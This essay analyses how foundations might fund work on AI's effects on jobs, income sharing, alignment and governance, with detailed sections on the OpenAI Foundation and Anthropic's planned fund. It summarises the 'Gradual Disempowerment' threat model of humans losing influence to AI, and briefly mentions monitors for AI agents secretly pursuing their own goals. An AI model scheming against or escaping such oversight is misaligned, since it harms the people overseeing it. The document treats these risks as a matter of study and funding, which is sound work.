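Some donors have already accepted this division of labour. The OpenAI Foundation's initial $250 million is meant partly for measurement and pilots, and Anthropic has set aside $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, according to the L.A. Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public*. ABC News reports that the economists David Autor, Erik Brynjolfsson and Raj Chetty are on RAISE US's advisory board, so the organisation should have the expertise to test its state programmes properly. Before paying for more studies, another donor should ask which ones these organisations have left unfunded.

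Governments don't reliably adopt what works, though. The Charles Stewart Mott Foundation helped pay for an early trial of sector-specific training, and in 2014 Congress wrote partnerships between employers and trainers into federal law. The foundation may deserve some credit, but many other people supported the idea. The trade programme that included wage insurance, however, stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, two years before Hyman and colleagues reported that the insurance paid for itself.

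Donors can reduce this risk by involving the agency that would run the full programme and agreeing in advance what result would justify expansion. If no agency can run the programme, a successful pilot would produce little more than a research paper. Donors should also budget for the work after the trial, such as estimating the cost for a whole state and drafting the rules.

### Sharing income when wages fall

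If people can no longer earn enough from work, they need another source of income. One proposal is a sovereign wealth fund, in which a government invests in shares and other assets and spends part of the return. Norway's fund, built from oil revenue, now holds about $2 trillion for 5.6 million people. Alaska puts part of its oil revenue into a fund that helps pay each resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000.

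A similar dividend for the whole United States, paying $1,000 a year to 340 million people, would cost $340 billion a year. If a fund could safely pay out 3% of its value each year, it would need about $11 trillion to cover that. Even very large private gifts would fall far short. The L.A. Times reports that Elon Musk plans to give every American child a share of SpaceX, which would be worth about $148 each, or $11 billion in all. Anthropic's proposed gift of 5% of its shares would be worth $100 billion if the company reached a $2 trillion valuation. At a 3% payout, that would give each American about $9 a year.

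Taxes could raise much more. A windfall levy would take part of a company's profits above a very high level. Under a hypothetical levy of 20% on yearly profit above $100 billion, a company earning $90 billion would pay nothing and one earning $600 billion would pay $100 billion. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes a voluntary version, in which companies promise in advance to share extreme profits. A company that doubts it will ever earn so much expects to give up little by promising, but a government can enforce a tax more easily than a promise.

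The main difficulty is deciding whose profits to tax. Competition may drive down AI developers' profits, leaving most of the gain with chip makers, landlords or companies that use AI. Companies can also move profits abroad, and a tax that only the United States collects would probably do little for call-centre workers in India or the Philippines.

Siddarth and Zaremba suggest that tax rates or dividends could adjust automatically to signs of trouble, such as a fall in labour's share of income, so that the response wouldn't have to wait for slow legislatures. But a rule that acted when labour's share fell below 55% would already have taken effect, even though nobody knows how much AI contributed to the fall. A better rule might require several measures to move together, including employment and profits in industries that use AI heavily.

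In the early stages of these proposals, a donor can pay economists to estimate who would bear a tax, lawyers to draft a fund's rules, and an agency to test whether it can deliver payments to people without bank accounts. One American guaranteed-income trial, which OpenAI and Sam Altman helped finance, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, or $36 million in total. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours less a week than a comparison group, and that their labour-force participation rate was 2 percentage points lower.

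Such a trial shows how households use money when most of their neighbours don't get it, but not what would happen to wages and rents if everyone got it, or whether voters would accept the tax. Donors can't fund a permanent national dividend themselves, so the work that remains after the design and trial is political.

### Whether losing economic importance could be catastrophic

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to treat the loss of human labour as more than an income problem. Institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence, along with elections and laws, gives leaders a reason to look after people.

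AI could weaken that dependence without any system trying to seize power. A company replaces workers because its rivals would otherwise undercut it, and a government automates its offices and army for similar reasons. If the state then gets most of its revenue from AI companies, it has less reason to educate citizens or listen to strikers. Those companies can use their income to influence laws and the media, which makes it harder for people to reverse the change by voting. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, even if each AI system does what its operator asks.

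Oil-rich states give the argument some support, since many governments that could live on oil revenue have been able to ignore their citizens. Norway, an important exception, was a well-established democracy before it found oil in 1969, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on taxing wages. But Norway still needed Norwegians to teach, police and run hospitals, so it never faced the full problem of a government that doesn't need its citizens' work.

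Recent American politics doesn't fit a simple link between wages and influence. Labour's share of income was at a record low in 2026, yet voters took control of Congress away from the Republicans in November, partly over living costs. Retired people also have considerable political power, though they do little paid work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that AI hasn't yet replaced the workers, officials and police on whom these institutions rely. That is reasonable, but it makes today's labour statistics poor evidence that the process has begun.

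A slow process also gives people time to notice and respond. Someone with a trustworthy AI adviser could ask it which laws would protect them, and large groups could use such advice to organise. But knowing about a problem doesn't remove the competitive pressure behind it. A country might see the danger and still automate its army because its neighbour has.

Even if the argument is right, most labour-market grants wouldn't do much to stop people losing influence. Retraining gives a worker another job, but it can't keep human labour important once AI can do that job too. A dividend replaces income but leaves people dependent on whoever controls the payment. In 2016, Alaska's governor vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, cutting the payment to $1,022 a person, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. In 2018, Alaskans elected a governor who promised larger dividends,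 but that remedy depends on the political influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose.

The grants that bear on catastrophic risk are narrower. A donor could fund work on public ownership that gives citizens voting power over companies, on legal limits to automating the police and army, or on ways to measure how many important decisions people still make. Most of this would count as AI governance. A board worried about catastrophe should compare such proposals with other governance grants, and judge retraining and wage insurance by how much they help workers who need a job.

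## Whether the priorities draw money and attention from each other

A foundation that pays for a wage-insurance trial has less left for alignment research, but that doesn't mean all spending on workers reduces spending on alignment. The priorities could also compete for attention or skilled people, and we can't infer much about one kind of competition from evidence about another. For example, a newspaper can cover layoffs and extinction in the same week, even though a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both.

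There is little evidence so far that talk of catastrophe makes the public care less about present harms. The priorities do compete for money, but how much depends on what each donor would otherwise have funded. Competition for people has been studied less than competition for money or attention.

### The charge that extinction distracts from present harms

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and three co-authors replied in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute she founded. They wrote that the letter ignored the harm companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking data, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power. They wanted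 laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products do.

Sarah Myers West made a similar objection in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, saying that a focus on hypothetical risks distracts from the regulation and enforcement needed now. The institute's *The AGI Mythology* later extended the argument, claiming that warnings of extinction make flawed systems look all-powerful, encourage a race with China and reduce the policy debate to whether AI should speed up or slow down. It also objects that talk of AGI treats workers as people a transformation will happen to, rather than as experts on how AI should enter their workplaces.

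Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie who writes about the politics of AI, predicts in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that jobs will crowd out other AI issues. Voters notice unemployment and vote on it, he argues, and they hear about it constantly from politicians who already have policies to offer. When OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate data-centre project at the White House in 2025, the executives promised enormous changes to science, and reporters repeatedly asked about jobs. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, Leicht discussed why even a little unemployment caused by AI could upend national politics. He also worries that concerns about bias, discrimination and the environment could take over a popular movement that began with AI safety.

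Both charges depend partly on a disagreement about the risks. Someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy will regard any attention to it as wasted, while someone who thinks it is likely will want it to displace other subjects. But researchers can test, at least in part, whether attention to one problem reduces attention to another.

### The survey experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is based on three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

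Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, a second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

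Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If these headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

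| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of existential headlines in an earlier study | Effect in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The table shows significance after correcting for the large number of tests. The only result that supports the distraction claim is the lower impact rating in the second study, and the larger third study did not replicate it. Participants in every group of the third study also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

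This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss present harms. The LessWrong forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

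Participants could rate themselves as more worried about every risk, but a funder with a fixed budget can give more to one cause only by giving less to another. A foundation officer who reads about extinction could remain just as worried about biased hiring software and still move grant money from that problem to extinction risk. The participants also read only five items each, so the experiments can't show how years of coverage affect editors, legislators or funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise concludes that the findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

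Institutions continued to address AI's present harms after extinction became a prominent subject in 2023. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, raising its yearly support from about $333,000 to $550,000. But Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 devoted three of its four roundtables on risks to subjects connected with catastrophe. These examples don't show what would have happened without the warnings about extinction. The warnings might have kept DAIR from receiving even more, or they might have helped it raise money by increasing interest in AI.

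### When donors' money is interchangeable

Spending on one purpose takes money from another if the donor would otherwise have spent it there. Suppose a fund that normally backs alignment research gives $10 million to a wage-insurance trial, and a workforce foundation gives another $10 million. The foundation's charter restricts it to jobs and training, so it could not have funded alignment. Of the trial's $20 million, half would otherwise have gone to alignment research and half to training programmes.

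Whether each grant does good on balance depends on what the donor gave up. In the earlier worked example, the last $1 million was worth 0.05 units for alignment and 0.01 for labour. If the foundation's ordinary training grants are worth 0.005 per $1 million, the same contribution to the trial has opposite results:

| | Alignment fund | Workforce foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Value of $10M for the trial | 0.10 | 0.10 |
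| Value of what the donor would otherwise have funded | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Net effect | −0.40 | +0.05 |

With these invented numbers, a campaign to raise money for workers does more harm than good if more than one dollar in nine would otherwise have gone to alignment. A donor who puts much more weight on labour would get a different threshold, but would still need to know where the money came from.

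NextLadder Ventures exists to help Americans on low incomes, so its money was never available for alignment. Coefficient Giving first divides much of its money between worldviews, so a labour grant from its global health budget would mainly displace health programmes, while the same grant from its AI budget would displace safety work. Some of RAISE US's partners also fund alignment research, so part of their money for RAISE US might otherwise have gone there.

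Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund could move money almost freely between the three priorities. According to the L.A. Times, it could make large gifts to nonprofits or send money directly to "specific populations", and the company has named job losses as one problem it might address. Until such a fund sets a separate budget for each priority, each group of applicants has good reason to see the others as rivals.

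Donors also react to each other. If the alignment fund pays for a $10 million trial that the workforce foundation was about to support, alignment loses $10 million and the trial gains nothing, because the foundation can spend its money elsewhere. But if the alignment fund spends $1 million on a study that leads the foundation to pay for a $10 million trial, labour-market work gains $11 million and alignment loses only $1 million. This is a reason for a donor considering its first labour grant to look for work that would bring in money from foundations that don't fund AI safety.

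Spending totals don't show how much these priorities have drawn funding from each other. Independent funding for AI safety grew fast in the same year that RAISE US announced its money for workers. Wider interest in AI could explain both, but either might have been larger without the other.

### Whether people can change fields

There seems to be no study of how easily economists, lawyers and machine-learning researchers can replace each other in this work. Their training suggests that most can't do so quickly. A labour economist would need years to learn to examine a model's internal workings, and few people who can do that could draft a liability statute.

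Alignment researchers would not become economists if $10 million moved from their field to wage studies. Some would probably go to AI companies, where senior machine-learning researchers earn $500,000 to $1 million a year, according to The Counterfactual, the blog that proposed spending billions on media and elections. At those salaries, $10 million would pay 10 to 20 of them for a year.

Some researchers, though, could work in more than one of these fields. The Alignment Project funds game theory, which many economists know well, and machine-learning researchers can work on verifying treaties. A machine-learning researcher can probably move into technical governance more easily than a lawyer can move into technical alignment, so new governance money could draw some people out of alignment.

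The priorities are likely to compete more for people who don't specialise. A good operations manager could work for an alignment laboratory, a policy group or a training charity, and a grantmaker who spends a month assessing wage insurance can't spend that month on proposals for detecting deception by AI. The Counterfactual estimates that AI safety has only 30 to 60 grantmakers. It also criticises the field's fellowships for training researchers while neglecting operations managers, communicators, recruiters and fundraisers. The Generator Residency, which it calls the first programme designed to fix this, planned to take only 15 to 30 people in the summer of 2026.

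Money has more influence over the long run because it affects what students choose to learn. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The spending produced people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Some of them might otherwise have studied discrimination or labour markets. The critics have a stronger case here than on public opinion, though nobody has measured what those people would have done instead.

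### Workers as allies

Supporters of a broad coalition think that worry about jobs could help pass laws against catastrophic risk. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% of American adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expect more jobs. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer rose from 61% to 73%. The survey covered 3,488 people in June 2026 and had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so chance is unlikely to explain the overall increase.

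AI safety has far fewer active supporters than local campaigns about data centres. About 200 people joined a San Francisco march in March 2026 that Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes as the largest AI safety protest in American history. Six months earlier, hundreds had attended a single planning meeting about a data centre in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that safety advocates will never match the industry's power unless they ally with other groups.

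Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about nearby harms such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. They argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. People who become more concerned may still not support a particular law.

Some alliances already exist. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, the California AI bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. In 2026, unions, faith groups, progressives and the conservative Steve Bannon backed the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration describes AI companies as running a "race to replace" people, first as creators and carers and then in most jobs and decision-making roles. It presents unemployment and loss of control as parts of the same problem,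 much as *Gradual Disempowerment* does. The declaration's principles, which number 34 according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), include independent safety standards.

Support has also gone the other way, with a safety group backing the workers' agenda. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces a letter about employers' use of AI that the institute, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and other groups sent to members of Congress. The letter deals with discrimination and workers' rights, and the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, added its name after it was sent.

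*We are fighting a shared battle*, a forum essay, claims that the actions needed against existential and other harms are broadly similar. This is true of some laws, such as those on incident reporting, whistleblower protection and legal liability, which could help both a worker harmed by an AI system and a regulator worried about sabotage. The claim applies much less to the contract terms unions have won. After the 2023 Hollywood strikes, studios could no longer force writers to rewrite AI-generated scripts, but this doesn't limit the models that AI companies train.

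### Shared measurement

Alignment researchers, regulators and labour economists all need to know what AI systems can do without help. A test of how long an agent can work before it makes a serious mistake helps them judge both how much damage the agent could do unsupervised and which jobs employers might automate. If a safety funder and a workforce foundation would both benefit from such tests, they can share the cost, and neither priority has to lose money to the other.

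The overlap is limited, since a test of whether a model can help someone build a pathogen is almost useless for forecasting wages. Employers may also take years to adopt a system that passes every test, so economists would still need payroll records and surveys of firms. Shared funding makes the most sense for broad tests of agents on realistic work and for access to companies' usage data.

### Whether a coalition would dilute the agenda

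Many safety advocates fear that their allies' concerns would push catastrophic risk out of the final law. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that popular movements need stable demands, while useful safety policies change with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be demanding something unworkable. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths and change tactics when the number stops falling, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. He expects a movement without such a measure to drift towards more popular causes, such as general hostility to technology companies.

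Leicht also thinks donors could damage existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he believes the opposition to the ban was persuasive because it looked spontaneous. If safety funders had paid to organise it, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as artificial.

The reply in Transformer is that existential risk already comes last among the public's worries about AI, so safety advocates may need a coalition to get it onto the agenda. To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose a safety bill has a 10% chance of passing without allies and a 30% chance with them, but allies may trade away its provisions on catastrophic risk. The alliance helps if those provisions have more than a one-in-three chance of surviving the negotiations. Leicht would expect a lower chance, and McCoy would probably say that 10% is too high for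 a bill without allies.

The evidence doesn't yet favour either side. SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, but the bill did not become law. Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers technology and labour, says unions lack one clear demand on AI policy. He told Understanding AI that Bernie Sanders's remarks about existential risk had alienated some people on the labour left. The groups have also backed opposing candidates. In a 2026 North Carolina primary, a super PAC led by Brad Carson, a founder of Public First, supported Valerie Foushee against Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* likewise finds little cohesion among striking writers, opponents of data centres and safety researchers.

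*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* still urges advocates to go to unions, churches and town halls, and suggests opposition to concentrated power as common ground. Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak credibly for one constituency on one issue, and he includes labour among the possible issues. His approach is safer for a donor worried about dilution. The donor could pay a union to hire its own AI policy staff and a safety group to draft a clause on independent testing, then ask both to support the clause without expecting either to adopt the other's whole agenda.

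## The foundations and funds created by AI companies

Much of the new money for alignment research, AI governance and preparing workers for AI will come from shares in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and Anthropic expects roughly a fifth of its shares to go to public purposes. These donors could outspend every independent funder of AI safety. But their wealth depends on the companies that safety research and regulation are supposed to restrain, so people disagree about what the money should fund and whether it can support work that hurts the companies.

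### What the OpenAI Foundation owns

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, leaving its foundation in control of a for-profit company. The foundation had started that year with only about $14 million on hand. Slashdot, quoting the New York Times on the first tax filing since the restructuring, divides the foundation's $167 billion in assets into about $140.2 billion of shares and rights to another $26.8 billion. The shares amounted to about 26% of the company, so a $100 billion change in OpenAI's value changes the foundation's assets by about $26 billion, slightly more than its largest pledge.

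凤凰网 describes the extra rights as warrants, which let their holder acquire shares later on agreed terms. When OpenAI restructured, it said the foundation would receive more shares under its warrant if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant therefore gives the foundation an additional financial interest in very fast growth.

### What it has funded

The OpenAI Foundation's 2025 grants went almost entirely to local charities. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that the foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations that December, nearly all of the $41 million in the tax filing. So it can't have granted more than about $1 million for alignment research that year.

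Nearly 3,000 organisations had applied, and about 7% received grants, which averaged roughly $195,000. Few of the recipients were dedicated to technology, according to the Associated Press (2025). The remaining $9.5 million of this first community fund went to six organisations in 2026, five working in health and one in journalism. They include Dollar For, which helps poor patients get hospital bills forgiven, and Every Cure, which uses AI to look for new uses for approved drugs.

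The foundation's larger programmes began in 2026:

| Programme | Announced | Amount | Stage at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's research | April 2026 | $100M | Grants |
| Public health data | September 2026 | More than $125M | Grants |
| Jobs and the economy | May 2026 | $250M | Pledge |
| AI resilience | A week after the jobs programme | More than $130M | Grants not yet final |
| First community fund | 2025 | $50M | Grants, $9.5M of them in 2026 |
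| Second community fund | October 2026 | $50M | Grants |

The foundation's 2026 grants in the table total about $415 million, assuming it completed the resilience grants. Health makes up 54% of that and resilience 31%. Including the whole pledge for jobs and the economy raises the total to about $665 million and lowers health's share to a third and resilience's to a fifth.

This is still about $335 million less than the $1 billion in commitments that 凤凰网 reported in December. The foundation may have approved grants it has not yet announced, or expanded the programmes in the table. The source of the $1 billion figure is also unclear. 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* attributes it to the tax filing, but the filing covers 2025 and can't show what the foundation approved in 2026. Both articles repeat other outlets' reporting, so neither independently confirms the other.

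The $25 billion pledge of October 2025 covers only health and AI resilience, so money for workers and community groups is additional. The foundation has not said how it will divide the $25 billion between health and resilience.

Siddarth and Zaremba don't say how they will divide the $250 million between measurement, help for workers and income sharing either. They want to measure who captures the value AI creates, which could reach workers as pay, firms as profit, customers as lower prices or governments as tax. They are also interested in using many AI agents to simulate how an economy might change. Some of the money will pay for work by the foundation's own staff.

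They expected to announce the first initiatives before the end of 2026. The October partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation may be one of them, since it includes projects on economic mobility. But it also covers public health, and the OpenAI Foundation may be paying its share from another budget.

Even less is public about AI resilience. Zaremba promised to name the recipients of the $130 million soon, but there seems to be no public list. If the foundation divided the money equally among its four resilience areas, model safety would get about $33 million, and alignment research would get only part of that. Manifund's guess that the foundation would give $250 million to AI safety in 2026 therefore looks high, unless the resilience programme grew a great deal later in the year.

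### Why alignment became "only one part of the puzzle"

Zaremba's first reason for moving beyond alignment is how widely people will use AI. As it spreads across industries and countries, he expects society to need independent research, public infrastructure, coordination between companies and new fields of expertise. Some of his examples involve misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure with AI-written code.

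He also says societies took millennia to protect themselves against fire and decades to make electricity safe, but will have only years with AI. In his view, they will have to build the protections alongside the technology.

The foundation chose areas where the risks are large and near and grants could have an immediate effect. Taylor had listed children, biosecurity and model safety in March, and Zaremba added cybersecurity, with a focus on organisations that can't afford strong defences. In biosecurity, he prioritises measures that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air.

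These criteria count against some alignment research. Indoor air cleaning can protect people soon after installation, while a theory of how to control superhuman AI may have no use for years and then turn out to be essential. A funder that requires immediate impact will tend to reject the theory, even if its expected value is higher.

Even if alignment alone would leave serious risks, the foundation still needs a reason for how much it gives to alignment, and for funding it from the same budget as research on children's use of chatbots. Zaremba notes that AI companies already invest heavily in model safety, and proposes to fund independent evaluators, public systems for checking how companies deploy models, and further alignment research. Outside funding for safety work has its best record so far in independent evaluation, so that would be a sensible place to start.

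### The dispute over the mission

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Critics of the foundation think this charitable purpose calls for safety work that few others fund, and that health already has many funders. Its defenders reply that safety is one part of a broader mission to benefit humanity. Taylor says the work includes both using AI to solve hard problems and preparing society for the challenges AI brings.

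OpenAI's documents don't settle how its foundation should divide its money, so it is more useful to compare how much good different grants would do. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised both to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to distribute AGI's benefits broadly. American law generally gives a charity's directors wide discretion within its stated purpose, so a court would probably not order them to move money from Alzheimer's disease to alignment.

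Health has many more funders than AI safety, but the size of the funding gap depends on which area of health is compared. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends about $48 billion a year, at least 30 times what independent funders expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. But the foundation's first health programme is for Alzheimer's, on which the NIH spends more than $3.5 billion a year. An extra $100 million would increase that spending by less than 3%, while the same amount would increase the expected AI safety funding by 6–8%.

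If doubling spending on AI safety would do as much good as doubling spending on Alzheimer's research, then with the logarithmic returns from the earlier worked example, the next dollar for AI safety would do two to three times as much good as the next dollar for Alzheimer's research. But someone who thinks that doubling Alzheimer's research would do five times as much good as doubling AI safety work should still prefer Alzheimer's research. Critics who think AI could kill everyone will expect doubling AI safety work to do more good, and that belief supports their position more than the number of health funders does.

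The foundation can also look for neglected work within health. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) argue that some very valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. They expect AI to make such data more useful. They think many remaining breakthroughs in biology will need new observations, whereas in parts of mathematics an AI system can make discoveries without them. One grant goes to OpenADMET, which is building open datasets on how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, so that researchers can test whether AI predicts these processes well. A drug company that paid for all this data would share the benefit with its rivals.

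Another advantage of health grants is that the foundation has little financial interest in which Alzheimer's treatment works, whereas a grant to someone who tests OpenAI's models creates an obvious conflict of interest. It could therefore make sense for company-linked donors to fund health and leave the most sensitive safety work to independent donors. This would work only if the independent donors had enough money, and the amount they expected to commit in 2026 was less than 1% of the foundation's assets.

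The critics' best argument may be that the OpenAI Foundation, unlike an ordinary health charity, bears some responsibility for the risks of advanced AI because it controls a company that is building it. People living near a chemical factory can reasonably expect the company's foundation to pay for pollution tests before it funds museums, even though the museums may do a lot of good. If the OpenAI Foundation accepts a similar duty, it should fund the best independent safety work before it compares health with other causes. Spending $1 billion a year on safety would still leave plenty for health, since that is only 0.6% of $167 billion.

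### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

Anthropic has promised $200 million for work on jobs and plans a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of the company's shares. Its founders have also pledged most of their holdings, and an employee programme matches shares that staff pledge to give away.

Anthropic connects the fund to jobs but has not reserved it for them. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* quotes the company's view that "given the pace of AI progress, bolder approaches may be needed." Anthropic has not announced any budgets or recipients.

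Anthropic went public in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, gives an offer price of $83 a share and a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November. Zinner's co-author is a bot, but the main figures come from the company's prospectus. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company, in shares without general voting rights.

The fund's 5% would be worth at least $44 billion at $88.91 a share. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, chief executive Dario Amodei's 241.9 million shares after the offering were 3.2% of the ordinary voting stock, which implies about 7.5 billion such shares. Allowing for Amazon and Google's 28%, the company has at least 10 billion shares in all.

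The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above an undisclosed baseline. Business Today notes that Anthropic has not explained how it will calculate these milestones or whether it will cap the fund's stake.

The fund's size could depend heavily on how the milestones are calculated. If the company's value rises to ten times the baseline and each milestone is 50% above the last, the company passes five milestones and the fund could reach 15%. With the same rise in value, if each milestone is another 50% of the original baseline, the company passes 18 and the fund could reach 41%. The extra shares are at the board's discretion, so it could also add none.

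The fund's size is tied to Anthropic's value, so if AI replaces many workers and makes the company enormously profitable, the fund will have the most to give when people most need it. But if competition drives down AI developers' profits while workers still lose their jobs, the fund could shrink as more people need help.

The fund still needed stockholder approval three days after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). There seems to be no public report of a vote since.

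Since the offering, a company owned by the seven founders has held 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. If the fund counts as such a matter, they can approve it without anyone else's support.

Anthropic would still control the money after approval, because the fund would be a company that Anthropic wholly owns. The public would gain only when the fund gave shares or cash to someone else. The OpenAI Foundation's directors have a legal duty to its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can take them to court. Anthropic's fund would answer to Anthropic, unless the company adopts rules that limit its own power.

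The personal pledges are larger than the fund. Anthropic says the fund, the founders and the employee programme will together devote roughly 20% of its shares to public purposes, so about 15% comes from the founders and the employee programme. The founders held about 1.67 billion shares after the offering, including some options, and 80% of those would be worth roughly $119 billion at $88.91 a share.

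Reports differ on what the founders promised. The Straits Times describes a pledge of 80% of their equity, while The New Indian Express says 80% of their wealth. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. A pledge of wealth would clearly cover that cash, but a pledge of equity might not. The difference is small compared with their remaining shares, but it will grow as they sell more.

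Some shares already belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity that let a donor take a tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. Financial Express reports that Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares held in such funds, worth about $411 million. The transfer is irreversible, so it is firmer than a pledge, but working charities receive no money until the fund makes a grant.

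### Giving shares directly to people

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, responded to Anthropic's announcement by recommending that Anthropic give the shares directly to the public. He plans to do something similar by giving SpaceX shares to American children. At the November price, the fund's shares would be worth about $130 per American.

Direct gifts are easy to check, and they keep a company from choosing its own critics because there are no grant applications to approve or reject. But someone who receives $130 can't fund a useful share of an alignment laboratory or a payroll survey, and has little reason to try, since the benefits would also go to people who didn't pay. The gifts would replace some cash transfers on a very small scale and leave alignment research and governance to other donors.

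Giving people shares instead of cash could also affect governance. Millions of families would own a little of an AI company and gain slightly when its share price rose. Musk's plan, at $148 a child, would probably not change many votes on AI regulation, but a much larger programme of the same kind might.

### Whether the money can pay for costly regulation

A law that cut OpenAI's value by 1% would make the foundation's shares worth about $1.4 billion less, a loss larger than all the grants the foundation had reportedly approved in eight months. This creates a conflict of interest even if nobody involved wants to get rich. A director trying to maximise the foundation's future giving could oppose the law in good faith, because the lost money might have helped patients and workers.

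The same director should also count the harm the law would prevent. Even a slight reduction in the risk of a catastrophe could easily be worth more than $1.4 billion of grants. However, the foundation's accounts would show the financial loss but not the accident that the law prevented.

The foundation's staff also have close ties to the company. Three of the five new leaders Taylor named in March had worked at OpenAI. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the health programme, came from Coefficient Giving, where he oversaw more than $500 million of science and health grants. But Zaremba, who would fund independent tests of OpenAI's models, is a co-founder of the company. He knows the technology well, but he would have to decide whether to pay people who might embarrass his former colleagues.

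Taylor and Zaremba mention independent testing and stronger industry standards, but neither offers to support binding rules. Zaremba cites the National Electrical Code as one of the things that made electricity safe. That code began as a private standard and became compulsory where states and cities wrote it into law. A foundation could follow this example by paying for similar work on AI, including research to help governments turn voluntary standards into law. American tax law would allow this, within its limits on lobbying.

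OpenAI itself funds some policy research. In August 2026 it chose 14 projects in the United States, the European Union, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026). Some will study how workers can share in productivity gains, and others will study AI safety or the exchange of information between countries. But the programme follows from OpenAI's own policy framework, and the company chose the winners from more than 400 proposals. Researchers at Yonsei University, for example, will use AI to assess how well South Korea's parliament checks its government, which could be valuable but poses no threat to OpenAI.

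Companies have also made small grants for tools that could reveal problems in their own models. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists more than $5 million for 11 recipients from a fund that several AI developers support. One recipient, Apollo Research, is building monitors that look for signs of an AI agent secretly pursuing its own goals. The monitors don't need access to the model's internal workings.

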